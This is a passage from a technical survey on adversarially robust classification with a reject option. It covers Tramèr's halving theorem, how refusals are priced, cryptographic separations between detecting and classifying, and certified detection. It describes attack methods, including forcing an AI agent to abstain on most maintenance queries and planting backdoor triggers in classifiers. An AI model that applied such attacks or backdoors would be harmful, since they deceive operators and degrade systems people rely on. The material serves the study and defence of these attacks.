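The two-point example shows that the radius can't be smaller for that data set, and a small change to Tramèr's halving construction shows the same for all data. The changed construction still builds the plain classifier from a rejecting classifier g, but when g rejects an input z, it searches for an accepted point only within (1−α)ε/2 of z.

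Take an input x on which g does not fail at α, and let the adversary move x to some z up to (1+α)ε/2 away. Every point in the search area is within

$$\frac{(1+\alpha)\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{(1-\alpha)\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

of x, so g either labels it correctly or refuses it. The search also can't come up empty, because going from z towards x by (1−α)ε/2 leads to a point within αε of x, where g has to answer. The plain classifier is therefore correct at z.

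Together with the theorem of Chen and colleagues, this means that the lowest stratified risk at α and radius ε equals the lowest plain robust risk at radius (1+α)ε/2, in any normed space and if we ignore computing time. Impossibility results for plain classifiers carry over as before, with a factor of 2/(1+α) in place of 2.

The same question arises in statistics. Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention*, study a detector that sees many samples and tries to decide which of two known distributions produced them, while an adversary may replace a share of the samples. Refusing counts as an error only if nobody tampered. Their detector answers if the frequencies in the sample are close enough to one of the distributions and refuses otherwise. In a footnote, they suggest requiring an answer up to some level of tampering and allowing refusals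 only above it, but they don't pursue this.

How much tampering a detector can withstand depends on when it may refuse to answer. Suppose it must decide from many tosses whether a coin is fair or lands heads 80% of the time, and an adversary may replace any tosses it likes, up to a share ε of them. Replacing a share of the tosses shifts the frequency of heads by at most that share, and the two coins' frequencies are 0.3 apart. The detector can withstand any ε below 30% if it may refuse whenever someone has tampered, and any ε below 15% if it must always answer. If it must answer until the adversary has replaced a share ε/2 of the tosses, the limit is 20%.

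### Who sets the price

The penalty for a refusal depends on the application, but so far researchers have mostly picked the values themselves. Chen and colleagues report results for steps at α₀ = 0, 0.05 and 0.1 and for ramps with t = 2 and 4. At a radius of 8/255, a step at 0.1 penalizes only refusals of images in which no pixel has moved by more than 0.8/255, which is less than one brightness level of a stored image. The rejecting classifier still keeps nearly all of its advantage at this setting, with a factor of 1.82. The ramps are stricter, with average α of 1/3 and 1/5.

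A more principled choice might be to make αε large enough to cover changes that happen without an adversary, such as camera noise or image compression. Robust risk with rejection already penalises some rejections of images with such changes, because clean photographs contain noise. But it counts only the noise already in each photograph, not the worst noise of the same size.

It is also unclear that the price should fall with distance. Chen and colleagues argue that a classifier can often label slightly altered inputs correctly, so it shouldn't refuse them, while for large changes refusing may be the best it can do. This is a reason to expect more from a classifier on small changes, but it doesn't show that refusing them should have a higher price. In their speed-limit sign example, taking over from the car requires the same effort however much somebody altered the sign. They do acknowledge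 that the price could depend on the input as well as on the size of the change.

Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani (2024), in *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification*, assign the same loss d, between 0 and 1/2, to every rejection. This follows Chow's rule for two classes without an adversary, which rejects an input if the probability of "plus" is between d and 1 − d. On the line, rejection with a constant loss remains useful up to a radius of 2, but the lowest total loss for radii between 1 and 2 is d instead of zero.

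Even a defender who knows the price of rejecting, d, may struggle to train for it. A loss that jumps between 0, d and 1 is hard to minimise directly, so trainers minimise a smoother substitute. Shah and colleagues prove that no convex substitute is calibrated for linear classifiers, meaning that getting close to the substitute's minimum doesn't guarantee getting close to the minimum of the original loss. Earlier work had found the same problem for robust linear classifiers without a reject option. Shah and colleagues propose two non-convex substitutes, but support them with numerical checks and synthetic data rather than a proof.

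Other researchers put the price somewhere else entirely:

- *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) covers systems that pass difficult cases to one of several experts, and gives each expert a consultation cost.
- Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, set a quota. The classifier must accept more than a chosen share of attacked inputs, and training aims for the lowest error rate among those it accepts. A quota limits the total number of refusals, but a classifier could meet it while refusing nearly every attacked image of one class.
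- Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, charge only for refusing clean inputs, as Tramèr does, and keep that error separate from the error under attack. They prove that enlarging the region where a classifier refuses always raises the clean error and lowers the adversarial one. This needs clean inputs to occur in the added region. On the line, refusing the gap between −1 and +1 costs nothing on clean inputs.

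All of these prices are based on an adversary who wants a wrong label, but some adversaries would be happy with a rejection. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes an attack on text classifiers that leaves the label correct and only sets off the attack detector. On a site that screens for hate speech, human moderators would keep checking posts that the classifier had labelled correctly, until they stopped trusting the detector. Robust risk with rejection would be zero here, provided that the detector does not flag unaltered posts.

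*ConfGuard* (2026) measures the same weakness in an AI agent that helps plan machine maintenance and abstains when sensor readings look too unusual. The agent's guarantee limits how often it abstains on clean data, but not under attack. An attacker who altered the readings forced it to abstain on 96.1% of queries, which left the work to the human planners.

On the other hand, an attack like this is hard to miss, because the operator can compare the refusal rate across all machines with the normal rate. The attacker loses the secrecy that makes wrong answers dangerous. This is probably the best argument for treating refusals as a minor harm, but it holds only if someone monitors the rate and can act on it. *ConfGuard* suggests a statistical test for surges in refusals and a limit on how many cases each machine can send to the planners, but evaluates neither.

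## Whether the defender knows which perturbations are possible

Under the halving theorem, a reject option gains the defender a factor of two, while in the random-subspace model it determines whether the defender wins. Both results are correct, but they differ in what the defender knows. Tramèr's plain classifier labels an input by searching the points it could have come from, so the defender must know which changes the adversary can make. In the random-subspace model, only the adversary sees the subspace S. A more general version of the halving theorem shows how much this knowledge matters.

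### The halving theorem without a distance

Tramèr leaves open whether a similar reduction exists for perturbations that no metric describes, but his proof needs only a small change to cover them.

Let U(x) be the set of inputs that the adversary may substitute for x, including x itself. Following Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, let U⁻¹(z) be the set of all inputs that the adversary could have turned into z. Call two inputs confusable if the adversary can turn both into the same input. The inputs confusable with x are then

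$$V(x) = \bigcup_{z \in U(x)} U^{-1}(z) .$$

Suppose a rejecting classifier g is robust to an adversary who may replace x with anything in V(x). Tramèr's construction, with one change, then gives a classifier f without a reject option. When g rejects z, f searches U⁻¹(z), instead of a ball around z, for an input that g accepts.

Suppose g is robust on an input x with correct label y, and the adversary perturbs x into some z in U(x). The search always succeeds, because U⁻¹(z) contains x and g labels x correctly. Every other point in U⁻¹(z), including z, is confusable with x, so g either labels it y or rejects it. Therefore f outputs y, which makes f robust to U on every input where g is robust to V.

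If U(x) is a ball of radius ε/2, then by the triangle inequality confusable inputs are at most ε apart, which recovers the factor of two.

The converse also holds. Suppose a plain classifier f is robust to U, and let g copy f but refuse z whenever f gives different labels to two points of U(z). If z is confusable with x, then U(z) and U(x) share a point, and f labels that point y. So if g accepts z, it labels z y. If we ignore computing time, the lowest risk against U without refusals therefore equals the lowest risk against V with them, for any U that the defender knows. This argument doesn't require midpoints. In the metric where all different points are at distance 1, no two different inputs are confusable at radius 1/2, so V is no larger than U and refusing doesn't help, as before.

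The set V already has another use in learning theory. *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (2022) starts with a plain classifier h, which may withstand V on only a tenth of inputs, and builds a classifier that refuses where h is not robust. On an altered input, the new classifier either refuses or gives the label that h gives the original, so under attack it answers wrongly only when h mislabels the original. A boosting algorithm uses such classifiers to withstand U on nearly all inputs. For a final robust error of 1%, h's error must be at most 0.05%. The lemma about the refusing classifier also appears in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023).

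### One patch or two

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image, here a square, in which the adversary may change the pixels arbitrarily. Tramèr points out that patch size is not a metric. It violates the triangle inequality. If the adversary paints 5×5 patches in two opposite corners of a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image, only a 32×32 patch covers the combined change.

The general version still applies to patch attacks. Two images are confusable under one-patch attacks exactly when they differ only inside two patches, because the adversary can make them identical by painting one patch on each. A rejecting classifier that withstands two-patch attacks therefore yields a plain classifier that withstands one-patch attacks, and vice versa.

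The number of patches matters here, and a larger patch doesn't make up for having fewer. Suppose the only two clean images are 32×32 and identical except at two opposite corner pixels, which are both black in one image and both white in the other. A classifier that accepts only these two images withstands any single patch up to 31×31. Yet no plain classifier withstands even a one-pixel patch, because the adversary can turn either image into the same image, with one black corner and one white. So a detector's success against one large patch doesn't imply that any classifier can correct a small one. Anyone applying Tramèr's plausibility test to a patch detector should compare its accuracy against two patches with the best plain classifier's accuracy against one.

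### A hidden subspace and a known one

Suppose the defender in the random-subspace model knows S for each input. The adversary can move the feature vector F(x) to any point of F(x) + S. The sum of two moves in S is also in S, so the vectors confusable with F(x) are exactly those the adversary can reach. V therefore equals U, and any classifier with a reject option that is robust to S yields one without it that is also robust to S. The reject option then gives no advantage, whereas for metric balls it can increase the robust radius by up to a factor of two.

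The search also takes little compute. The thresholded nearest-neighbour rule accepts some point on a known line if a stored vector lies within the threshold of the line, so the defender computes at most 50,000 distances for CIFAR-10. In the best setting of the experiment in *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks*, robust errors and clean refusals added up to 8.1%. A plain classifier given the line for each image would therefore be wrong on at most 8.1% of images. The linear layer, which was not given the line, was wrong on all of them.

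This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which applies to a single division of feature space, fixed before the adversary draws S. A classifier that knows S can use a different division for each input.

If the defender doesn't know S, any feature vector could have come from any other, and the search would return accepted points from every class. The general theorem would need a rejecting classifier that withstands movement in every direction, and none exists. The thresholded rule withstands movement in most subspaces, which is enough against an adversary who gets a random one but not for Tramèr's construction.

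It is less clear that the subspace is hidden in practice. In the worked example of Balcan, Blum and colleagues, clean inputs have whole-number coordinates and the adversary moves them by at most 1/4. A defender who sees the input itself can recover the original exactly by rounding each coordinate to the nearest whole number, so a classifier with no reject option can be perfect on this example. The impossibility theorem covers only classifiers that see nothing except the features.

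Similarly, with photographs, the defender has the altered image and the network, and the usual evaluations fix the pixel radius in advance. The defender could in principle search the nearby images and run each through the network, which is Tramèr's construction at half the radius, but this would take too much computing time. For image classifiers, the hidden subspace is therefore probably best read as a stand-in for this infeasible search.

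The public rating of employers is a better fit. Earlier work on such strategic behaviour assumes that the rating body knows how a company's changes move its features, or can find out by experiment. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* covers a rating body that doesn't know. Being able to refuse to rate a company helps such a body, but would no longer help if it had better information.

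### Learning with a list of possible attacks

A defender may also have partial knowledge of the possible perturbations. Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, study a learner that has a list of perturbation types guaranteed to include the true one, U\*, and sees labelled clean examples but no attacks. They use the same loss as in robust risk with rejection. They mostly assume that some classifier that never rejects, in a known class H, has zero robust risk under U\*, so a learner that knew U\* would gain little from rejecting inputs.

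The simplest list contains balls of one norm with different radii. Not knowing the radius is then no reason to refuse. The learner can take the largest radius at which some classifier in H still gets every training example right under attack, and whatever withstands that radius also withstands the smaller ones. Tramèr's construction doesn't need the radius either, although he doesn't say so. f can use the accepted point nearest to z, however far away it is. The original x is accepted and lies within ε/2 of z, so the nearest accepted point does too, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

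This fails without the guarantee of a perfect classifier. In an example from Lechner and colleagues, a quarter of inputs are x₁, with label 1, and the rest are x₃, with label 0. The adversary can turn x₁ into x₂, and may or may not be able to turn x₃ into x₂. If it can't turn x₃ into x₂, the best label for x₂ is 1, with zero risk. If it can, the best label is 0, with a risk of 1/4, and answering 1 raises the risk to 3/4. The defender can't tell from clean examples which case holds, but a classifier that rejects x₂ has zero risk with rejection in both.

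Refusing also becomes necessary when no perturbation type on the list contains the others. Suppose −3 has the label "low" and +3 the label "high", and the adversary can move inputs on one side of zero by up to 4 and those on the other side by up to 1. If the negative inputs can move further, any threshold between 1 and 2 is perfect. If the positive inputs can move further, the threshold must be between −2 and −1. The correct answer at 0 is "low" in the first case and "high" in the second, so every plain classifier has a risk of at least 1/2 in one of them.

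Lechner and colleagues, whose example this adapts, prove a stronger version in which each side can have any radius. In that version, the learner fails even if it can submit classifiers to an oracle that either confirms a classifier is robust on a given input or returns a successful attack. When the two radii nearly fill the gap between −3 and +3, only a narrow range of thresholds works, and the learner can't be sure of finding one with a finite number of queries.

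Their solution trains one strategy on the assumption that only negative inputs move and another on the assumption that only positive inputs do. The first puts its threshold close to +3 and the second close to −3. The combined classifier answers only where the two agree, so it refuses nearly everything between the two clean inputs. It is therefore robust to every pair of radii that the promise allows, without needing the radii as input.

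The same method works for any list that splits into k nested families. For ℓ₀, ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ balls of unknown radius, k is 4. The learner trains a strategy for each family and answers only where all k agree. If each strategy has a robust risk of at most η for its own family, an attack can produce a wrong label only if it causes an error in the strategy for the true family, which happens for at most a fraction η of inputs. If the combined classifier refuses a clean input, at least one strategy has mislabelled it.

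To keep the total risk below τ, Lechner and colleagues count pairs of strategies that might disagree, and require η = τ/(2k²+1). It is enough to count the strategies themselves, which gives a total risk of at most kη. For k = 4 and a total risk of 5%, each strategy may then fail on 1.25% of inputs instead of 0.15%. Their sufficient number of training examples is

$$O\!\left(\frac{v\,2^{v}\,k^2\log(k/\delta)}{\tau}\right),$$

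where v is the VC dimension of H and δ the probability of an unlucky training set. By the simpler count, k can replace k². The factor 2^v comes from an older method for known perturbations. Hanneke and Shaeiri have since removed it for that problem, but their bound is for a learner that knows the perturbation type.

### Refusing when nothing is known about the attack

Lechner and colleagues then consider a list that contains every conceivable perturbation type. Their learner answers only where all the classifiers in H that fit the training data agree. By the promise, one of those classifiers withstands U\*, and the learner's answers always match that classifier's label, so no permitted attack can make the learner answer wrongly. The only remaining risk is that it refuses clean inputs.

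That risk depends on H. Lechner and colleagues require H to have a finite disagreement coefficient, which bounds how much of the data the classifiers in H can disagree about when each is close to the best one. For thresholds on a line, the coefficient is at most 2, and about 212 examples are enough for the learner to refuse at most 5% of clean inputs with 99% probability. For intervals, the coefficient is infinite, and the learner may refuse nearly every clean input, for the same reason as the cautious learner in the sequential game.

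The promise also rules out attacks that would fool every classifier in H. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues drop it for attacks that move an input by some distance, and assume only that H contains the true labeling function. Their learner either refuses or gives a label with a radius η, and guarantees that the label is correct for the original input if the adversary moved it by less than η. For example, if H is the set of thresholds and the training examples are at −3 and +3, an input at 5 gets the label "high" with radius 2, because every threshold that fits the data labels all points within 2 of 5 as "high". They prove that no learner with this guarantee can offer a larger radius at any point. Whoever uses the label still has to judge whether an attacker could have moved the input by η or more.

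In sequential prediction with injected inputs, there is no set of perturbations to know. The learner doesn't know the function f\* that gives the correct labels, and if it did, it would never need to refuse. In the random-subspace model, even a defender that knows the label of every clean feature vector may have to refuse, because it can't tell which one the adversary started from.

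## Whether limited computation separates detecting from classifying

The halving theorem puts no limit on computing time, and nobody knows a fast way to do its search for an accepted point when the rejecting classifier is a neural network. So there could be data on which a fast rejecting classifier succeeds and every fast plain classifier fails. Here "fast" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the input.

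Checking a proposed answer to this search is quick, because it takes one run of the rejecting classifier and one distance measurement. If P = NP, every search whose answers are quick to check can be solved quickly, so Tramèr's construction and the consistency check would both be fast. Any proof of a computational gap between rejecting and plain classifiers therefore has to assume at least that P ≠ NP. In practice the proofs assume more, usually that some cryptographic problem is hard.

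### Tasks that defeat every fast classifier

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, consider several possible reasons why all known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much training data, or the data are sufficient but the computation is intractable. They prove that the last of these can happen for learners that see only approximate averages over the data (the statistical query model).

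Later work replaced this restriction with the cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) state in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* that, under this assumption, there is a task on which an adversary can defeat whatever any fast learner produces almost every time by changing a vanishing share of the input's bits.

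Tramèr notes that the halving theorem doesn't extend such results to rejecting classifiers. Hardness sometimes applies to them anyway, for a different reason. One example uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. Inputs of class 0 contain 10,000 bits generated from a 100-bit seed, and inputs of class 1 contain 10,000 truly random bits. Each input also includes one extra bit that gives its label.

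On clean inputs, a classifier only has to read the label bit. A slow plain classifier can ignore that bit, try all 2¹⁰⁰ seeds and check whether the long string is close to one of the outputs, which works even after an adversary has altered 1,000 bits. A fast plain classifier fails after one alteration, because an adversary can always set the label bit to 0, and a fast classifier can't learn anything useful from the remaining bits.

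A fast classifier with a reject option also fails, for the same reason as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. If an adversary flips the label bit of a class-0 input, no fast algorithm can tell the result from a clean input of class 1. The classifier can avoid mislabeling the altered input only by rejecting or mislabeling clean inputs of class 1, so its robust risk with rejection is at least about 1/2.

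So a reject option doesn't help on this task, not even by the usual factor of two. It can help only if a fast algorithm can detect altered inputs.

### Codes that are easy to check and hard to correct

Error-correcting codes provide data of that kind. For example, each clean input can encode a random 500-bit message in 5,000 bits, each the parity of a randomly chosen subset of the message bits. The subsets are chosen once and used for all inputs. The label is the first bit of the message.

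A rejecting classifier can quickly solve the 5,000 linear equations for the message and output its first bit, or refuse if the equations have no solution. A learner can work out the necessary equations from about 520 clean examples. Almost certainly, any two valid inputs differ in more than 1,500 places, so an adversary who alters up to 1,500 bits can only cause a refusal, even with unlimited computing time.

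By the halving theorem, a slow plain classifier that looks for the nearest valid input withstands 750 altered bits. A fast plain classifier probably can't. If the adversary flips each bit with probability 10%, or about 500 bits in all, predicting the first message bit is a form of learning parity with noise, a problem that cryptographers assume no polynomial-time algorithm solves. The obvious method is to guess 500 positions that the adversary didn't flip and solve the equations there, but a random guess is right only about once in 10²³ attempts.

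Tramèr names finding an efficient version of his reduction as the main open problem, but thinks such a version is implausible, at least by his decoding approach. The code example supports his view and shows that, if learning parity with noise is hard, no fast procedure of any kind can turn every fast rejecting classifier into a fast plain one at half the radius. This result holds under the strict definition of robust risk, in which the adversary has unlimited time.

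### Signed inputs

Garg and colleagues instead limit the adversary's computing time. They ask whether a classifier can be safe because adversarial examples, though they exist, are too hard to find. Tramèr cites them for the hardness of robust learning, but they take that result from earlier work.

Garg and colleagues use digital signatures in their construction. The holder of a secret key can sign a message by attaching a short string to it, and anyone with the matching public key can check that signature. Without the secret key, producing a valid signature for a new message is infeasible. The construction starts with any task and any classifier h for it, however vulnerable. Each input in the new task consists of an original input x, a signature of x and the public key. The rejecting classifier answers h(x) if the signature is valid and refuses otherwise.

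Altering only the signature either causes a refusal or leaves the answer unchanged. Altering x requires a new signature, which the adversary can't forge. The construction stores the public key in an error-correcting code, so that replacing it takes more changes than the adversary is allowed to make. Otherwise, the adversary could substitute its own public key and sign the altered x. Each input has its own pair of keys because a learner sees only examples, and a single key for the whole task would give it extra information.

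Against fast adversaries, the risk is then at most h's error on clean inputs plus a negligible amount, even if the adversary may alter a constant share of the encoded key. An adversary with unlimited time can try every possible signature, so if b changes are enough to fool h, the number of changes this adversary needs is only b plus the length of the signature.

Tramèr's construction fails on this classifier because its unlimited search can forge signatures. When the classifier rejects an altered input, the search for a nearby accepted point may return the original, but it may just as well return the altered x with a forged signature, which gives a wrong answer. The halving theorem remains true but does not apply here, because it assumes that no accepted wrong answer exists within the radius. For this classifier such answers exist and are only hard to find.

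The task with the label bit allows a comparison of fast rejecting and fast plain classifiers on the same data, which Garg and colleagues don't make. Suppose its inputs are signed with 512-bit signatures and each public key is encoded in 10,000 bits, with a code that corrects 1,000 errors. The rejecting classifier checks the signature and reads the label bit, and fast adversaries who alter up to 1,000 bits can't make it answer wrongly. But an adversary can set the label bit and the signature to zero with at most 513 changes. A fast plain classifier then has only the long string to work from and can't do better than guessing.

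Lengthening the encoded key to a million bits raises the rejecting classifier's radius to 100,000 but leaves the plain classifier's radius unchanged. The gain from rejection against fast adversaries therefore has no fixed limit.

A second construction by Garg and colleagues exploits the adversary's limited computation without rejecting any inputs. Inputs with label 1 contain many copies of a valid signature, inputs with label 0 contain many copies of an invalid one, and the classifier answers 1 if any copy is valid. A fast adversary can neither forge a valid signature nor invalidate every valid copy, so the risk is almost zero, but an adversary with unlimited computation raises it to 1/2. Unlike the first construction, this one can't protect an existing classifier.

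A camera that signed its photographs would put the first construction into practice. It would stop someone from altering the file between the camera and the classifier, but not from putting stickers on a road sign, since the camera would sign the photograph of the doctored sign.

### Batches of arbitrary inputs

The models discussed so far limit how far the adversary can move an input. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) drops that limit and bounds only each party's computing resources, measured by circuit size. The defender trains a classifier and gives it to the attacker, who replies with a batch of inputs of any kind. The defender then accepts or refuses the whole batch. It must usually accept clean batches, and at most a share 7ε of the answers in an accepted batch may be wrong, where ε is the classifier's allowed error on clean data.

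With ε = 1%, an attacker can hide 20 harmful inputs among 980 clean ones, and the defender meets the standard without detecting any of them. The guarantee therefore suits someone who cares about average accuracy over many queries, but it would give little assurance to the driver of a single car.

Głuch and colleagues prove that every classification task permits at least one of a defence of this kind, a watermark, or a transferable attack. A watermark lets the maker of a model plant errors that other people can neither remove nor recognise. A transferable attack is a fast method of producing inputs that look clean and defeat every defender with comparable resources. Rejection is useless against a transferable attack for the same reason as in the label-bit task. The proof also suggests that, whenever a defence exists, about T² units of computation are enough to defend against an attacker who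 can use T units. Tasks with a finite VC dimension always have a defence, even against attackers with unlimited computation.

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares two ways of responding to such a batch. In defence by detection, the defender either accepts the published model's answers or flags the batch. In defence by mitigation, the defender may also replace the answers with its own. The attacker can submit anything, but runs in polynomial time and sees fewer examples than the trainer.

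For classification, Gluch and Goldwasser prove that a defence by detection exists exactly when a defence by mitigation does. A detector becomes a mitigator by returning the model's own answers along with its flag. In the other direction, the detector runs the mitigator and flags the batch if the mitigator does, or if the mitigator's answers differ from the model's on more than a 4ε fraction of the inputs. On a clean batch, the model and the mitigator are each wrong on at most 2ε with high probability. Each input has one correct label, so at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree, and they disagree on at most 4ε. If the detector accepts an attacked batch, the mitigator is wrong on at most 3ε and the model disagrees with it on at most 4ε, so the model is wrong on at most 7ε.

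They point out that their conversion, unlike Tramèr's, preserves running time and number of examples. But the resulting mitigator may still flag a batch, so it is not a plain classifier. The theorem shows that a defender who can already refuse gains nothing by recomputing labels. It doesn't cover a defender who must always answer, so the code example is consistent with the theorem.

The equivalence fails for generative tasks, because two good models may give different valid answers to every clean input, and disagreement is then no longer a sign of an attack. To prove that a real separation exists, Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task with levels of difficulty:

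1. An input at level k includes a proof that k different signatures exist, and a valid answer is an input about √k levels higher. Signatures come only from training examples, so a model trained on K examples can handle inputs up to about level K.
2. The attacker feeds the model its own answers until it fails. This yields an input that is too hard for the model and takes hardly any examples.
3. Half of all clean inputs are encrypted, so the attacker encrypts the hard input as well. The detector then can't tell it from an ordinary one.
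4. A mitigator doesn't need to recognise the attack. It draws about √K fresh examples after receiving the input, and these are enough to answer correctly.

When the trainer has a million examples, the mitigator needs on the order of a thousand more, but no detector succeeds even with vastly more examples than the trainer had. The proof assumes that several advanced cryptographic tools exist, including encryption that allows computation on encrypted data. A later version of the work, with Struss as a third author, presents the result as an advantage of computing at answering time. Detecting is harder than answering correctly on this task, the reverse of what people usually expect. However, the task was designed to show this and has little in common with labelling photographs.

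### Planted errors in a decision tree

Deciding whether to reject an input sometimes takes much less computation than learning the right answer. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who alters the classifier itself. The trigger is an input drawn at random, and the attacker changes the classifier's answer there while changing it on at most a tiny share ε of all inputs. The defender receives one classifier and one input, and must judge whether the input is a trigger. The defender could learn the original function from examples and compare its answer with the classifier's, but the paper shows that for decision trees with evenly distributed yes/no inputs, a single evaluation of the tree is enough.

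The defender can simply refuse inputs that end at a deep leaf. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and the defender refuses every input that reaches depth 17 or more. A random input reaches any particular leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the rule refuses under 0.8% of clean inputs. If a trigger ended at depth 16 or less in both the original and the altered tree, every input that shares both paths would also get a changed answer, and such inputs make up at least 2⁻³² of the total. This can't happen if the attacker has changed fewer than one answer in about 4.3 billion. The trigger must then end at a deep leaf of the altered tree, except in the 0.8% of cases where it already did in the original.

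The rule works because the attacker doesn't choose the trigger and must leave nearly all other answers unchanged. An adversary who chooses the input and leaves the classifier alone faces neither constraint. In other settings, correcting errors is easier than detecting them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) removes backdoors that are cryptographically impossible to detect. The idea resembles a way to repair a program that adds numbers but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To compute x + y, one picks a random u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the results. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time, so a majority vote over many choices of u is almost always right, even though nobody has found out which sums the program gets wrong.

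### Whether photographs resemble these tasks

Tramèr calls the distributions in the hardness results unnatural. He argues that people recognise slightly altered photographs, so some efficient process must be robust on such data. This is a good reason to doubt that photographs are like the label-bit task, which has no fast robust classifier.

A weaker argument concerns what training can find. The McEliece encryption scheme of 1978 uses codes with a hidden structure. Anyone who knows the structure can correct errors quickly, but to everyone else the code looks random. If the inputs come from such a code, a fast robust plain classifier exists, but a fast learner that sees only clean examples and their labels presumably can't find it. Learning to reject altered inputs is still easy. Human vision also shows that a robust classifier exists, and evolution may have used far more computation to find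 it than any training run can.

Still, there is little reason to think photographs have the property that makes rejection so powerful in these examples. A valid codeword satisfies thousands of exact equations, and a signed input passes an exact test, so almost any alteration can be detected. Clean photographs are noisy and varied, and they satisfy no known test of this kind. Limiting the attacker's computing time doesn't seem to help either, since a few steps of PGD usually fool an ordinary network.

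Garg and colleagues leave open whether such limits could ever protect an image classifier, but they show that proving it would be difficult. If fast attackers do measurably worse than unlimited ones on data that a fast program can generate, then some problems in NP are hard even on average, which nobody has proved. A claim that a detector is safe because attacks on it are too hard to compute would therefore have to rest on an assumption, as cryptographic schemes do.

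A detector that fails Tramèr's plausibility test might therefore still be as accurate as claimed, if it exploits a real computational gap between detecting and classifying. But its inventors should then be able to name a property that clean photographs have and that an attacker can't give to altered ones without a lot of computation.

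## Certified detection and certified classification compared

A certificate needs no assumption about what attackers can compute, because it covers every point in the perturbation ball. The usual score is certified accuracy, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines as the share of test images for which a verifier proves robustness within the ball. A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs, and an image may still be robust when the verifier finds none.

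### Interval bounds on a small network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest popular certificate. The verifier replaces each pixel's value with a range of values and works out the range of every neuron, layer by layer. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score, no perturbation in the ball can change the answer.

In the earlier example of two points on the line, the input is +1 and its label is "plus". Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and uses h₁ as the score for "plus" and h₂ as the score for "minus". At ε = 0.9 the input lies between 0.1 and 1.9, so h₁ is at least 0.1, h₂ is 0, and the certificate succeeds. At ε = 1.4 the input lies between −0.4 and 2.4, so h₁ could be as low as 0 and h₂ as high as 0.4. The certificate fails, which is correct because the network outputs "minus"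 at −0.4.

We can add a third output that means "refuse" and always scores 0.5. At ε = 1.4 the score for "minus" is at most 0.4, which is below the refusal score, so the adversary provably can't cause a wrong label. This guarantee holds for every ε below 1.5, compared with 1 for the plain network.

Interval bounds treat neurons as if they varied independently. In the example, the ranges allow h₁ = 2.4 together with h₂ = 0.4, although no input makes both positive. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) explains that these errors accumulate from layer to layer. A slower verifier, β-CROWN, uses tighter bounds. It also splits an undecided neuron's range into on and off parts and checks each separately, so N undecided neurons can require up to 2^N checks.

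### Training a network to refuse provably

With a refusal output, the verifier has to show that for every perturbed input x′ and every wrong label k,

$$\max\{s_y(x'),\, s_\bot(x')\} \ge s_k(x') ,$$

where s denotes the network's scores. The correct label may win at some points of the ball and refusal at others, so checking each of them separately is too strict. Suppose the last hidden layer is a single number z between 0 and 1, the correct label leads k by 3z − 1, and refusal leads k by 1 − 2z. Either lead can be as low as −1. But 40% of the first plus 60% of the second is always 0.2, and a weighted average can only be positive if at least one of the two numbers is. The verifier therefore looks for the weights that give the best worst case.

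Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, trained networks for this condition by minimising a sum of three losses:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{robust}} + \lambda_1 L_{\mathrm{robust}}^{\bot} + \lambda_2 L_{\mathrm{natural}} .$$

The first term is the worst-case loss in the ball when only the correct label is acceptable, and the second is the worst-case loss when a refusal is also acceptable. The third is the loss on unaltered images, so a larger λ₂ gives more weight to clean accuracy. Because the two worst cases can't be computed exactly, training minimises upper bounds on them derived from the intervals.

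On CIFAR-10, a classifier with a reject option has a certified robust error of 63.63% at 8/255, with 55.6% error on clean images. At 16/255, its certified error is 67.92% and its clean error is 66.37%. IBP training without a reject option has a certified error of 68.44% at 8/255 and 78.12% at 16/255, so the reject option lowers certified error by about 5 points at the smaller radius and 10 at the larger. At 8/255, it also lowers clean accuracy by 5 points.

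### Several refusal outputs

In a network whose last layer is linear, the feature vectors on which any one output scores highest form a convex region, which contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A single refusal output therefore can't cover inputs on two opposite sides of the clean data without covering the clean data too. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which clean numbers cluster around 0 and altered ones around −10 and +10, with a third of all inputs in each cluster. A linear detector with one refusal output errs on about 34% of inputs. With two refusal outputs, the detector can refuse inputs below −5 or above +5, and the error falls to about 0.45% (the paper proves only that it is below 10%).

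An extra layer could merge several refusal outputs into one without changing any decision, but interval bounds get looser with depth. In a test on 400 points, the verifier failed on 13 for a network with two refusal outputs and on 21 for an equivalent network with one more layer.

Adding refusal outputs doesn't always help. On CIFAR-10, small networks improved with up to four refusal outputs, but did worse with ten than with one because several outputs ended up detecting the same altered images. Baharlouei and colleagues added a penalty for refusal outputs that contribute too little to the certificates, which made the number of outputs matter much less.

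The table shows their errors for larger networks as accuracies. They trained each network at a slightly larger radius than the one in the table.

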